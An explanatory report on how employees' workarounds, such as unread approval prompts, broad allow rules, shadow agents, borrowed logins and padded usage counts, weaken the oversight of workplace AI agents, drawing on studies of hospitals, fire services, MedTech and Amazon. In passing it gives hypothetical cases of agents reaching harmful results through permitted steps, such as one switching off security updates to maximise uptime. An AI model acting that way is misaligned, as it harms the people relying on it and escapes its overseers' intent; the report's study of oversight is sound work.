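# How workplace workarounds shape the real oversight of enterprise AI agents

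## What oversight of workplace agents is meant to do

An enterprise agent is AI software used at work that chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies that give employees these agents usually also set controls. They approve some tools and forbid others, limit what the agent can reach, make it stop for permission, have someone check the result and keep a record. Most of these controls require an employee to do something, and employees have long found their own ways to use the systems their employers impose on them. A company's actual oversight can therefore differ a good deal from the oversight set out in its policies.

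Many large firms now use AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June of that year. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. Of the respondents who described their own use of AI at work, 1,078 were executives or senior managers and only 195 were staff who manage nobody, so the survey is better evidence of what companies have rolled out than of how most employees work with agents.

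### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent takes actions, whereas a chatbot returns text and leaves the next step to the person reading it. There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives a practical definition, intended for finding agents on company laptops. It defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools (a command line, the file system, a browser) that act on its surroundings.

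A workplace agent runs in a loop. A program sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model's output names an action, such as opening a file. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text the model receives, and calls the model again. This continues until the output marks the task as finished or something stops the loop. Nobody has to write down the steps in advance, and two runs of the same request may take different steps.

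Canale and Soulis point out that an agent on an employee's machine acts with that employee's privileges. If a developer can delete a database, a coding agent running under her account can generally delete it too, unless someone has blocked it from doing so.

### One request, five controls

Suppose a company's software has charged some customers twice. A developer opens a coding agent and types "fix this billing bug". The agent searches the code, finds that the program resubmits a payment whenever the bank is slow to answer, edits two files and runs the tests. It may then propose a script to refund the customers. Between the request and the refund stand various guardrails, a guardrail being any technical limit or written rule that should keep an agent's actions within bounds. (IMDA uses the word more narrowly, for mechanisms that monitor and constrain behaviour as the agent runs.)

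The company's first control is its choice of tool. Before developers use an approved agent, security staff can examine where it sends the code, who stores the code and what the agent can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping a registry of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent not on it. These controls depend on the developer working in the approved product. If she pastes the billing code into an agent on a personal account, the company's prompts and logs don't apply, and whoever checks the fix may not know where it came from.

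The usual principle for access rights is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the tools and data the task needs. Here that would be the billing code and a test database, but not the live payment system. IMDA adds that the person who authorises an agent should not be able to give it permissions she lacks herself. It also prefers limits that hold regardless of what the model produces, such as blocking a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it.

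A well-drawn access limit works even when no one is paying attention. It contains the damage if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. But somebody has to draw the limit narrowly and keep it narrow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. The developer with the billing bug faces the same temptation on a smaller scale. When the agent can't access the test database, the limit works only if she requests the necessary permission and waits, instead of lending the agent a login with access to everything.

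An approval prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. IMDA would put prompts before high-stakes steps, irreversible steps such as payments and deletions, and behaviour outside the agent's normal pattern. Its guidance includes the default settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese company Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. Shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, also need approval, which can be made permanent for a project or a command. Network requests need approval too. For a complicated command, CodeBuddy shows the developer a plain-language explanation of its effects. It can also prompt her again for a suspicious variation on a command she has already permitted.

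In the billing case, the approval prompt that matters appears before the refund script touches real accounts. The developer will catch the error there only if they read the prompt, understand it and are willing to refuse. IMDA acknowledges that this is difficult because of alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far.

Once the agent has finished, a person reviews the result, ideally before it reaches customers. Review can catch problems that the earlier controls cannot, because an agent can produce a bad result through a series of permitted steps. It might stop the double charges by removing the retry altogether, so that some customers pay nothing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates to avoid restarts. The reviewer needs enough time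 and knowledge to notice such problems. IMDA doubts that everyone has the knowledge, particularly people who have an agent write software they could not have written themselves. The reviewer also relies on the developer to be honest about which parts the agent wrote and which parts she has tested.

Finally, logs should record what the agent did, with which tools and under whose identity, so that the company can reconstruct an incident or notice a pattern. They also show how many people use the agent, how often, and how they respond to its requests. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, since a very low rejection rate or a very quick answer may indicate rubber-stamping. All of this depends on employees working where the company is recording and not tailoring their activity to the metrics. Someone also has to read the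 logs, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe as long, repetitive and loosely structured. They also warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

Few companies would apply all five controls at full strength to every task, and doing so would be unwise. One of IMDA's cases is Dayos, which sorts support tickets into tiers. About 60 per cent are matters like password resets, which the agent settles with the user while a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must sign off on the repair. The remaining 10 per cent, including security changes, are off limits to the agent. The lack of advance approval for password resets is not a failure of oversight, because Dayos decided that reversible errors could wait for the audit.

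### What counts as a workaround

Employees can fall short of each of these expectations without meaning harm. A developer with an angry customer on the phone may press "allow" without reading the request, or borrow a colleague's login. Information systems researchers call this a workaround, though they differ on what the term covers.

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) defines a workaround broadly, as a "goal-driven adaptation, improvisation, or other change" to an existing way of working that people make to get past something they see as an obstacle. The obstacle may be a broken machine, an established practice or an expectation of management, and the goal may be the organisation's or the person's own. In one example, nursing homes used ordering software that blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff entered several smaller doses of the same drug to reach the full amount, without raising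 the matter with the pharmacist or the physician, so the excessive dose went through while the safeguard was still running.

*Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) later reviewed 84 papers to see what researchers call a workaround. The definitions fell into five groups, but the behaviour the papers described varied less. The review defines the term more narrowly than Alter does. In its definition, a person who finds the prescribed route blocked takes "an alternative path to the same goal" without removing the block. The person may use the system in a way its designers did not provide for, bypass it, or use it properly while running something else alongside. The definition does not require secrecy, so it includes workarounds that managers know about and prefer to an expensive redesign.

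Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk's definition is narrower than Alter's because it requires a workaround to pursue the same goal as the prescribed route. Alter's examples include organisations that bring in extra staff for the week of an audit. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk would exclude such cases, because no prescribed route leads to the goal of looking better than one is. An employee who sends an agent pointless requests to make her usage figures look healthy is probably not working around anything on the narrow definition, but she is on Alter's. His definition seems more useful for studying oversight, since she spoils a record that her managers rely on. A workaround here therefore means a deliberate departure from the prescribed way of using a system, made to get past an obstacle or reach a goal.

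Mistakes are not workarounds on either account, because they lack intent. A developer who decides to stop reading prompts has adopted a workaround, but one who misreads a prompt and approves the wrong deletion has not. Someone who has clicked "allow" so often that she no longer notices doing it falls somewhere between the two. Sabotage is harder to classify. Alter excludes attacks by outsiders but does not rule out sabotage by people who work in the system. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk discuss a worker, from an earlier study, who brought in viruses from his child's computer to disable his work computer for days. They decline to call this a workaround, and they are surely right, since he wanted to break the machine rather than get past it.

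Open refusal differs from both. An employee who tells her manager that she will not use the agent has disputed the requirement, and the company knows that she objects. Refusing becomes harder under mandated use, where the employer requires or measures use of a system. A quiet workaround may then be easier, although pressure from management is only one of the causes of workarounds that researchers have proposed.

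Shadow IT is technology that people use for work without the approval of their organisation's IT department. It overlaps with workarounds, but the two are not the same. A developer who turns to an unapproved agent because the official one cannot open the billing code is using shadow IT as a workaround. If she instead approves every prompt in the official agent without reading it, she is working around a control without using shadow IT. An agent that someone uses for work without approval is a shadow agent, and it poses a more serious problem than older shadow IT because it can take actions as well as store data.

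### Intended and operating oversight

Intended oversight means the checks on agents that policy and system design describe, while operating oversight means the checks that take place in daily work and what they catch. Auditors make this distinction when they test both whether a control's design is sound and whether the control operates.

The developer fixing the billing bug might use the approved agent, but with a login that reaches the live payment system. She might allow eleven actions in a row, reading perhaps the first three. A colleague might then glance at the changes and approve them because the tests passed. The log would record all of it, but nobody would open it. A manager with a checklist could tick all five controls, and the refund script would still have reached real accounts without anyone having thought about it. Oversight can also go beyond what policy requires, as when a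 careful developer recalculates each refund by hand.

Some companies have little intended oversight to compare with what happens in practice. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for a 2026 report, and only 21 per cent said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Such a model would include clear limits on what agents may decide alone, monitoring, and audit trails. These are self-ratings, so the true share could well be lower.

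The standard remedy for weak controls is to layer them, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend overlapping layers so that no single failure is catastrophic. This is good advice when the layers fail independently. With workplace agents they may not, because the same hurried person often picks the tool, supplies the login, answers the prompts and does the first check of the result. Pressure from one deadline can therefore cause several layers to fail at once. How far does oversight in practice differ from what was intended, and at which control does the difference begin?

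## Why people work around systems they must use

People worked around compulsory software long before any of it contained AI agents. Researchers have watched them do it in finance offices, warehouses, fire stations and hospital wards. Some were avoiding work, but many more did it because the system was keeping them from helping a waiting customer or patient.

### From obstacle to workaround

Alter defined workarounds and also set out a theory of how they arise, which describes a series of steps and the factors that affect each one. In one of his examples, a hotel chain limited email attachments on its staff network to 2 or 4 megabytes and blocked the common social networks.

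The series starts with the goals of managers, system designers and staff, which may not match. The hotel chain wanted to restrict traffic on its network, while its sales and marketing staff wanted to keep in touch with customers. One hotel's IT manager complained that the sales manager was sending 10 to 15 emails with attachments every afternoon, although sending them was largely the sales manager's job.

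The next factor is the structure of the work, which consists of the prescribed process, rules, performance targets, monitoring and rewards. Some of this structure was never designed, because past workarounds tend to become routine. People see a need for a workaround when something in this structure or in their immediate situation keeps them from their goal. They may be mistaken, but someone who doesn't know that the system has the function they want is as stuck as if it were missing.

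When someone looks for a way around a system, the options she can think of depend on what she knows. Alter cites engineering analysts who had learned that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids, so they entered the pipes as cold to get usable answers. People who don't understand why a procedure exists can also work around it, but Alter expects their workarounds to cause more new problems. The hotel staff knew that guests had a much faster network and that mobile devices could connect to it.

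Before working around a system, an employee considers how much it would help, how much effort it would take, whether monitoring might expose it, whether colleagues would approve, and whether it would be wrong. She may decide to put up with the obstacle instead. One marketing manager at a hotel chain paid for a private network connection himself and used it from home. His boss and the hotel's general manager tacitly supported him, which must have made the risk look small.

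A workaround can take a minute to carry out, or months if somebody has to write software. The person who uses it sees the local consequences, which are that the work gets done or the workaround fails. The wider consequences fall on other people and systems, often as false information or as a problem moved elsewhere. Alter recounts a case from an AT&T switching station that handled telecommunications for New York's airports. After a run of false alarms, someone disabled the warnings that the equipment was running on batteries, having weighed the nuisance of the alarms against a risk that would fall mostly on strangers. A manageable power failure then grew, through a series of errors, into an incident that grounded flights for 85,000 passengers. The missing warnings were only one of many causes.

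Alter traces workarounds to obstacles and conflicting goals, either of which can be enough to cause one. An employer who aligned everyone's incentives perfectly would therefore still see workarounds, because scanners would still break and forms would still lack the right boxes.

Workarounds also change over time. One may begin in seconds, when a nurse under pressure skips a step. Over days or weeks, her colleagues may adopt the shortcut as a routine, and over months or years the hospital may build it into the official procedure, though often it never does. Alter cites hospital interns who handed down a list of workarounds to the next intake. The new interns presumably gave little thought to the alternatives, since they learned the workarounds as part of the job. This fits awkwardly with a theory in which each person identifies an obstacle and decides what to do about it.

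The evidence for Alter's theory is weaker than its diagram suggests. He repeatedly revised the diagram to fit examples he found in some 300 articles, so their fit doesn't independently test the theory. He acknowledges that many of the original accounts lacked the detail to confirm his sequence. He also found no accounts of workarounds that people considered but never attempted, which would show those designing controls what deters people.

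*A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-Enabled Business Processes* (Röder, Wiesche and Schermann, 2014) looks separately at the weighing step, applying the theory to health care, accounting and innovation management in the car industry through 38 interviews. One hospital system prompted physicians for a reason each time they opened a patient's record, so that management could trace access. On ward rounds, physicians left the field blank, typed filler characters or pasted in a reason from another record. They entered a real reason when they were working on a different ward or opening the record of someone outside their usual set of patients.

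Röder and colleagues conclude that employees weigh the time they save against the risk of exposure, case by case. People tend to present their habits as decisions in interviews, so this weighing may be less deliberate than it sounds. Still, physicians skipped the check when access was routine and did it when somebody might later ask questions. An auditor who only counted blank fields could have thought the control was working less well than it was.

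### Avoiding the system, then bending it

Alter's steps take the obstacle as given, but people's idea of the obstacle changes as they learn the system. *Enacting Integrated Information Technology* (Boudreau and Robey, 2005) traces this change in a case study of a large government agency with a new enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. ERP software ties activities such as purchasing and accounting into one set of records and fixed procedures, and it has a reputation for giving users little flexibility. Users first avoided the system as much as they could, then used it but worked around its constraints in ways nobody had intended. Boudreau and Robey call the first response inertia and the second reinvention.

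*A Learning-Based Model of Quality of Use* (Boudreau and Seligman, 2003) describes what appears to be the same fieldwork. Over fifteen months in 1999 and 2000, the research covered a public organisation with 3,000 employees in the southeastern United States, and included 74 interviews with 65 people and attendance at 30 meetings and training sessions. The organisation had installed the system's financial modules on time and on budget and regarded the project as a success. Months later, many employees still struggled with the software while others used it skilfully, and the difference puzzled the project's leaders.

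Alter reports that many people at the agency Boudreau and Robey studied avoided the system by attending few or none of the voluntary training sessions. Many also kept filling in paper forms and left "power users", their more expert colleagues, to enter the data. Others used the system but reinvented parts of it. One user recorded a credit card payment in a field meant for a statistical code, to get round a deficiency that Boudreau and Robey describe as "assumed". A count of log-ins or transactions would have included this person as a user without showing that the record was wrong. Boudreau and Seligman similarly criticize much research on technology acceptance, which tends to measure how much people use a system and neglects how well they use it.

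"Improvised learning", prompted by project leaders, power users and peers, moved people from avoidance to reinvention. It made up for ineffective formal training, according to Robey (2003) in a seminar abstract on the same research. But a colleague who shows you how to get the system to accept an order is quite likely to show you her workarounds too. Managers who see use rising after a slow start may therefore be seeing the spread of competence, workarounds or both.

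### Who decides what is harmless

Researchers have tried to distinguish harmless workarounds from harmful ones. In *Resist, Comply or Workaround?* (2006), Ferneley and Sobreperez studied two workplaces that allowed staff little discretion. One was a menswear firm that rents out formal clothing, where they did 15 interviews and about 20 hours of observation. The other was a regional fire service in the United Kingdom, where they held 14 individual and 24 group interviews with fire officers.

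They distinguish resistance, which is opposition or challenge to a system, from the workaround that may follow it. Resistance can be positive, when people want to support or improve the work, or negative, when they want to oppose or deceive. A workaround is harmless if it does not significantly affect the flow of work or the accuracy of the data. It is a "hindrance" workaround if people use it to avoid a procedure they find too slow or burdensome, and essential if they could not complete the task without it.

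The clothing firm's staff picked jackets, shirts and shoes for each order as it moved round the building on a conveyor, scanning a barcode under a personal login. Some started on the next order before it reached them. This was harmless because the customer still got the right outfit and the firm still got its data. The fire service had a clear hindrance workaround. If officers recorded a burnt-out stolen car as arson, they had extensive dealings with the police, but if they recorded "spontaneous combustion" they had very few. People at every level of the service accepted that recorded arson was much lower than actual arson, and the public heard about the fall in percentage terms. Ferneley and Sobreperez count the reports that crews pieced together from memory after a fire as an essential workaround, because the reporting system assumed a single author but no single officer had seen the whole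 incident.

The three labels describe different things. "Harmless" describes an effect, "hindrance" describes how the procedure seemed to the person avoiding it, and "essential" describes a need, usually as the workforce judges it. Ferneley and Sobreperez accept that the categories overlap and that managers and staff may sort the same act differently, but their own classifications are sometimes generous. Clothing pickers scanned garments under one another's codes to help a colleague with a hangover, in return for cigarettes, or because a bully insisted. Ferneley and Sobreperez class some of this as harmless because the data that management required stayed intact. But the individual counts were false, and the firm used its data for purposes that included setting targets.

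Ferneley and Sobreperez list surveillance and targets as one of four conditions behind the workarounds they saw. Fire engines had to reach incidents within a target time, so crews pressed the "arrived" button when they were getting close. If they were already late, they "forgot" to press it, and the matter had to be settled by phone. The other conditions are procedures that force work into a fixed sequence, users' failure to engage with the system, and workplace culture, since officers who were too keen on filling in forms could expect mockery. The man who infected his own work computer with viruses was one of these fire officers, and the wait for a repair gave his station two or three days without reports.

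Tightening a control that people already evade can make the records worse. Alter cites a study of an organisation whose quality group required project plans on a standard form. Staff sometimes entered invalid data to gain time until they knew more. According to the study, insisting on the forms might only bring in more invalid data.

Several of these workarounds needed more than one person. *Enacting computer workaround practices within a medication dispensing system* (Azad and King, 2008) focuses on cooperation in a hospital, and treats workarounds as adjustments that people make to computer-based procedures in a particular setting. Azad and King found a pattern of four workaround practices around a single function of the hospital's system, with considerable variety in roles, timing and interactions. *Situated Practices of Computer Workarounds in a Hospital Medication System* (2008), a conference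 paper that seems to concern the same case, explains some workarounds as resting on an "alternate negotiated order", meaning roughly that staff have agreed among themselves on rules that differ from the official ones.

If that is right, correcting one employee will achieve little, because her colleagues still expect the unofficial procedure. Controls that rely on one person to check another will also be weaker, because two people who share a workaround don't check each other independently, even if the policy assumes they do.

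### A safety check on the ward

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined a control with the same basic form as an approval prompt. A machine compares what a person is about to do with what she should do, and interrupts if the two don't match. The researchers worked mainly at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and in a group of four hospitals on the East Coast, between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed 29, sat in on staff meetings and analysed a month of the system's logs. A staff team at the Midwestern hospital also identified 202 ways that giving medication could go wrong, 92 of which involved the barcode system.

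The prescribed procedure has seven steps. The nurse scans her own badge, collects the drugs and checks their labels against the patient's electronic medication record. She then scans the barcodes on each drug and on the patient's wristband, gives the drug and documents this. The scans should confirm that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. If something does not match, the system alerts her by sound, on the screen or both. She can correct the mistake, or override the alert and record why. She can also override the system when a barcode will not scan. The check happens at the bedside because hospital staff are far less likely to catch an error made there than one made earlier, when the physician orders the drug or the pharmacy prepares it.

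Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround. The most striking involved spare copies of patients' wristbands, which nurses fixed to carts, doorjambs, supply rooms and clipboards, or wore on belt rings and around their sleeves. When a nurse scanned one of these, the drug matched the patient on the copy and the computer recorded the patient's identity as confirmed, although nobody had checked who was in the bed.

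Other workarounds were less inventive. Nurses carried several patients' medications at once. When a dose came in several packages, they scanned one package repeatedly, assuming the packages were identical. They left the cart in the corridor, where they could not see its alert, or muted the alarm so it would not disturb patients. Some recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. Many hospitals required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, but the second nurse sometimes did so without looking at them.

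The researchers identified 31 probable causes and judged none of the workarounds malicious. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and some carts would not fit through the door of the patient's room. Patients chewed, soaked or lost their wristbands. The pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets when the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40-milligram tablet. Some barcodes were crinkled, torn or covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Nurses did not want to wake a sleeping patient or take equipment into an infectious patient's room. Some nurses also stopped reading labels because they trusted the system's alarm to catch any mistake.

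Most of these causes led to more than one workaround. The slowness or difficulty of the standard procedure contributed to 14 of the 15, and problems with technology and with the organisation of work contributed to all of them. For this reason Koppel and colleagues doubt that restating the rules, or adding more, would help much. They argue that following the policy should, with rare exceptions, be easier than evading it. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of qualitative studies, similarly reports that barcodes improve accuracy but that interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work easily undermine the gain.

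In December 2005, staff at the four East Coast hospitals logged 307,698 medication administrations. In 31,772 of them, or 10.3 per cent, they overrode the medication check and gave a reason that the researchers could classify. They overrode the patient check in 6,035 of 142,203 cases, or 4.2 per cent.

These figures are shares of all administrations, so they do not show what share of warnings nurses dismissed. They also do not show how many drugs were wrong, because the study did not measure errors or harm. In about three-quarters of the medication overrides (24,620), nurses said only that the barcode would not scan, without indicating whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. Another 5,062 involved drugs with no readable barcode. By the nurses' own account, then, most overrides happened because the check failed to run, rather than because they rejected a clear warning.

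The override log also misses some of the worst workarounds. A nurse who scans a copied wristband gets no alert to override, so her entry looks the same as if she had scanned the patient's own wristband at the bedside. Koppel and colleagues caution that their override data do not directly show how common workarounds are. Direct observation has limits too, because the nurses knew that someone was watching them and probably followed the procedure more closely than usual.

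A check that people override in a tenth of cases can still prevent a great many mistakes, and the scanner was clearly worth having. Between June 2006 and May 2007, users at the four East Coast hospitals apparently responded to 23,828 mismatch alerts by changing the drug or the patient instead of overriding. That is nearly four for every thousand times that staff gave a drug or identified a patient. It is not known how many mismatches got past the scanner, so the proportion it caught is also unknown.

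### How far the comparison with agents goes

All of these studies predate workplace AI agents, so applying them to agents is an inference, based on the similar choice the person faces. An approval prompt, like a ward alarm, interrupts someone who is trying to finish a task. Usually the action is fine and she gains nothing from the interruption. The delay is certain and immediate, whereas the benefit of stopping is rare and may go to somebody else. In Alter's terms, each needless stop makes a workaround slightly more attractive. Developers could also become overconfident if they come to rely on the agent's safety features as some nurses relied on the alarm.

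The 10.3 per cent figure is not a forecast of how often people will bypass checks on agents, because many overrides on the ward came from torn labels, damaged wristbands and dead batteries. People using agents will face other obstacles, such as an access request that takes two days or a test environment without the file they need.

A bigger difference between a medication scanner and an AI agent is that the agent chooses its own actions. A nurse who skips the scan knows which medicine she is about to give and to whom. She may be wrong, but the scan was a second check on her own judgement. A developer who approves an agent's prompts without reading them may not know which command comes next, so the prompt could have been the only point at which a person considered it. Narrow limits on the agent's access may still keep the damage small.

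Agents also let people skip checks in bulk. The nurses overrode the scanner one administration at a time and had to give a reason for each override. Many agent products offer a quicker option, an allow rule, which is a saved setting that lets a class of agent actions run without a prompt. If an agent runs 100 commands of a permitted type each working day, a rule that a developer saves in early January will have removed about 5,000 prompts by the middle of March. She made one decision about the command on her screen, but the rule has since allowed thousands of others, including some for tasks that nobody had thought of when she saved it. The closest equivalent on the ward is the muted alarm, though the nurse still had to scan with the alarm muted.

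A saved allow rule also removes the chance to reconsider, which people keep when they have to repeat a workaround each time. The physicians whom Röder and colleagues interviewed skipped the reason field on ordinary rounds but filled it in when the access was unusual. They could do this because the system prompted them every time. Once a developer has saved a broad allow rule, the agent no longer asks, and she may never learn that a command was unusual.

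A company's IT department may be able to see which allow rules employees have saved, restrict them to low-risk commands or turn the option off, whereas a hospital ward manager cannot easily find every spare wristband. A narrow rule, such as one for running tests, might improve oversight by sparing people prompts that were not worth reading. If company policy permits such a rule, saving it is not a workaround, even if it removes many checks.

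## Required use and usage targets

The nurses, hotel staff and fire officers in the earlier studies were mostly trying to get some other task done when the system got in their way. But when an employer requires people to use AI, using the system becomes a task in itself. An employee with no complaint about any guardrail may then still have a reason to misuse an agent, because her usage figure looks low.

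### When people cannot refuse

Researchers built the standard models of technology adoption mainly by studying people who were free to decline. In those models, people who find a system useful and easy to use intend to use it, and most then do. When use is voluntary, it is a fair sign of acceptance, since a clerk who dislikes the software will stop opening it.

In *Do I really have to?* (2002), Susan Brown and colleagues studied bank employees whose employer had made a new computer system compulsory. Beliefs, attitudes and intentions were not related in the same way as researchers had found in voluntary settings. This makes sense, because someone who dislikes a compulsory system still intends to use it if she wants to keep her job. Her reluctance is more likely to appear in how she uses it, such as how carefully she enters the data or whether she reads the output.

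A year later, Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight earlier models into one in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*. They followed employees at several organisations introducing new systems, some compulsory and some optional. Among other influences, they measured whether each employee believed that people important to her thought she should use the system. This belief had a significant effect on intentions to use the system where use was compulsory, mainly while people were new to it, but not where use was voluntary. A manager who announces that everyone should be using AI may therefore get plenty of willing answers in the first few months, but she will learn little from them about whether the tool is any good.

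Symbolic compliance means appearing to follow a rule without serving its purpose. *Make Way for the Algorithms*, a 2021 study by Stella Pachidi and colleagues, describes how this happened in a sales organisation that was introducing analytics software. People who thought the change undesirable pretended to go along with it without really changing how they worked. Their pretence helped to bring about the full change they had hoped to avoid. Symbolic compliance can therefore distort later decisions as well as monthly usage figures, because managers may assume the acceptance was real.

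### A quota of 200 queries

Usage counts seldom show what people did with a tool, but Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) had the text and time of every query that employees sent to an AI assistant at a large Chinese medical-device company, which they call MedTech Corp in *When Less Is More*. The assistant is a chatbot, not an agent, and answers questions using the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to draw up a customer profile and a pitch in about 10 minutes, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by hand.

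MedTech opened the assistant to its non-production staff, about 5,000 people, on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent had tried it. The chief executive's office then ordered all non-production staff to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay, for repeated failures. The share who had ever used the assistant rose to 46 per cent by the end of April and 59.1 per cent by the end of June. The order evidently got many people to try the tool. But about two-fifths of the staff in the study had still not sent a single query after three months, so the mandate did not work as written, even with fines.

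Employees who did use the assistant watched their query counts closely. Of the monthly totals above zero, 12 per cent were exactly 200, and 95 per cent were no higher than 220. Each working day accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries in the first half of the month, but 7 to 8 per cent in the last few days. Gong and colleagues classed 31 per cent of the queries as low quality because they were personal, unrelated to work, or identical to one the employee had already sent that month.

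A language model classified queries as work-related or not, and its labels closely matched those of three people who labelled a sample of 1,000. The 31 per cent estimate of padding could still be too high or too low. Some employees may have repeated a question to get a better answer, although the repeats at MedTech clustered near the monthly deadline. The measure also misses anyone who changed a word before resending a query, or who asked a sensible question about a product and ignored the answer. Both are easy to do, so the true share of padding was probably higher.

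In July, after branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters halved the target. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches mistook it for a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately, while fifteen were still enforcing the old target in December. Because branches switched at different times, Gong and colleagues had a natural experiment. They could compare employees in branches that had and had not switched in the same month, after allowing for stable differences between individuals.

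The lower target cut the average employee's monthly queries by about 29, or 30 per cent. About 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. Other queries fell by fewer than three, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Monthly sales rose by 7 per cent among the sales staff, more than 500 people in eight branches. The study cannot separate the possible reasons, which include less time spent filling the quota, better use of the assistant and less of a rush at the end of the month.

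The comparison is between a high target and a lower one, so it is not evidence that MedTech should have had no target. Padding continued under the lower target. Query totals clustered at 100 instead of 200, and 18 per cent of queries were still repeated or off-task.

MedTech could have discovered all this itself, since its platform had stored every query from the beginning. But the company enforced the rule by the count alone, and headquarters looked at neither usage nor content before it halved the target. Anyone who had read a few hundred queries from the last week of April would probably have noticed the problem.

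### Amazon's tool policy and leaderboard

Amazon's case is closer to the subject because it involves coding agents, but the evidence is thinner and comes mostly from press reports and company statements. In November 2025 Amazon's leaders sent employees a memo favouring Kiro, the company's own coding agent. Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools its staff already used, but it did "not plan to support additional third party, AI development tools" (Reuters, quoted in Tangermann, *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*).

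Many engineers objected openly. In an internal forum thread, about 1,500 employees endorsed formally adopting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026), which summarizes a Business Insider report. Kiro also runs on Anthropic's models, so the dispute was largely about the tool built around the model. Some employees also found it awkward to sell Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, when they could not use it in their own production work. Amazon replied that it had no explicit ban on Claude Code, only stricter requirements for production use, and that roughly 70 per cent of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January.

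Both figures can be true, and the same engineer may be counted in both. An engineer who opened Kiro once in January and then signed up for Claude Code in the forum still counts as a Kiro user. Her log-in shows that she had Kiro and tried it, but only the forum thread shows what she thought of it.

About six months after the memo, Amazon changed course and made Claude Code available, Tangermann reports, drawing on Business Insider. The company said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would follow a week later. Both would run on Bedrock, a service Amazon controls. A spokesperson said that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83 per cent of engineers used it.

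Amazon also set a target in May 2026 for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026), and then ranked individual developers by the number of tokens they consumed. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or produces, often a word or part of a word. Providers usually charge by the token, so the count is a reasonable measure of computing used, but it is a poor measure of work done, particularly with agents. At each step, the program resends the growing record of the task to the model, so an agent that tries ten wrong fixes will usually consume far more tokens than one that finds the right fix at once.

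Amazon employees soon found that they could raise their counts without doing any more work. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) describes how some of them set autonomous agents to work on unnecessary tasks to climb Kirorank, which ranked people by their activity in Kiro. People in the technology industry call this practice "tokenmaxxing". Amazon had to pay for the computing. Tilo does not say how many employees did it or how much of the total they added, so its extent cannot be compared with MedTech's 31 per cent.

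Amazon closed the leaderboard within weeks, in either May or June (Human Resources Director published two accounts with different dates). Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon said at the time that the leaderboard was a beta dashboard and had never been a formal or approved tool. If so, the ranking that led people to run needless agents was itself close to shadow IT. Amazon has since replaced raw token totals with a measure called normalised deployments, which tracks whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code.

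Rankings probably encourage more padding than quotas do. At MedTech, almost everyone stopped soon after reaching 200 queries because further queries brought no benefit. On a leaderboard, a higher count always helps, and competitors may be padding their counts too. Amazon's weekly target is much milder. A developer can meet it with one request a week, so meeting it reveals little about how they work.

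In October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). Its engineering leaders said they wanted to judge people by long-term outcomes but had sometimes used token counts, tool adoption or the number of code changes instead, because outcomes take time to appear and are hard to trace to a cause. They called these measures "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex.

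Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, presented the guidance mainly as a warning, whereas Tilo emphasised what Amazon was keeping. Both readings are fair. The leaders also wrote that the flawed measures had so far correlated well with results, and that people who neither adopted AI nor raised their output were falling behind. They considered it appropriate for engineers to use the measures, with care and judgement, when thinking about their careers. Tilo notes that the memo does not specify whether the figures count in formal reviews or promotions. An ambitious engineer could reasonably conclude that she should keep her figures high.

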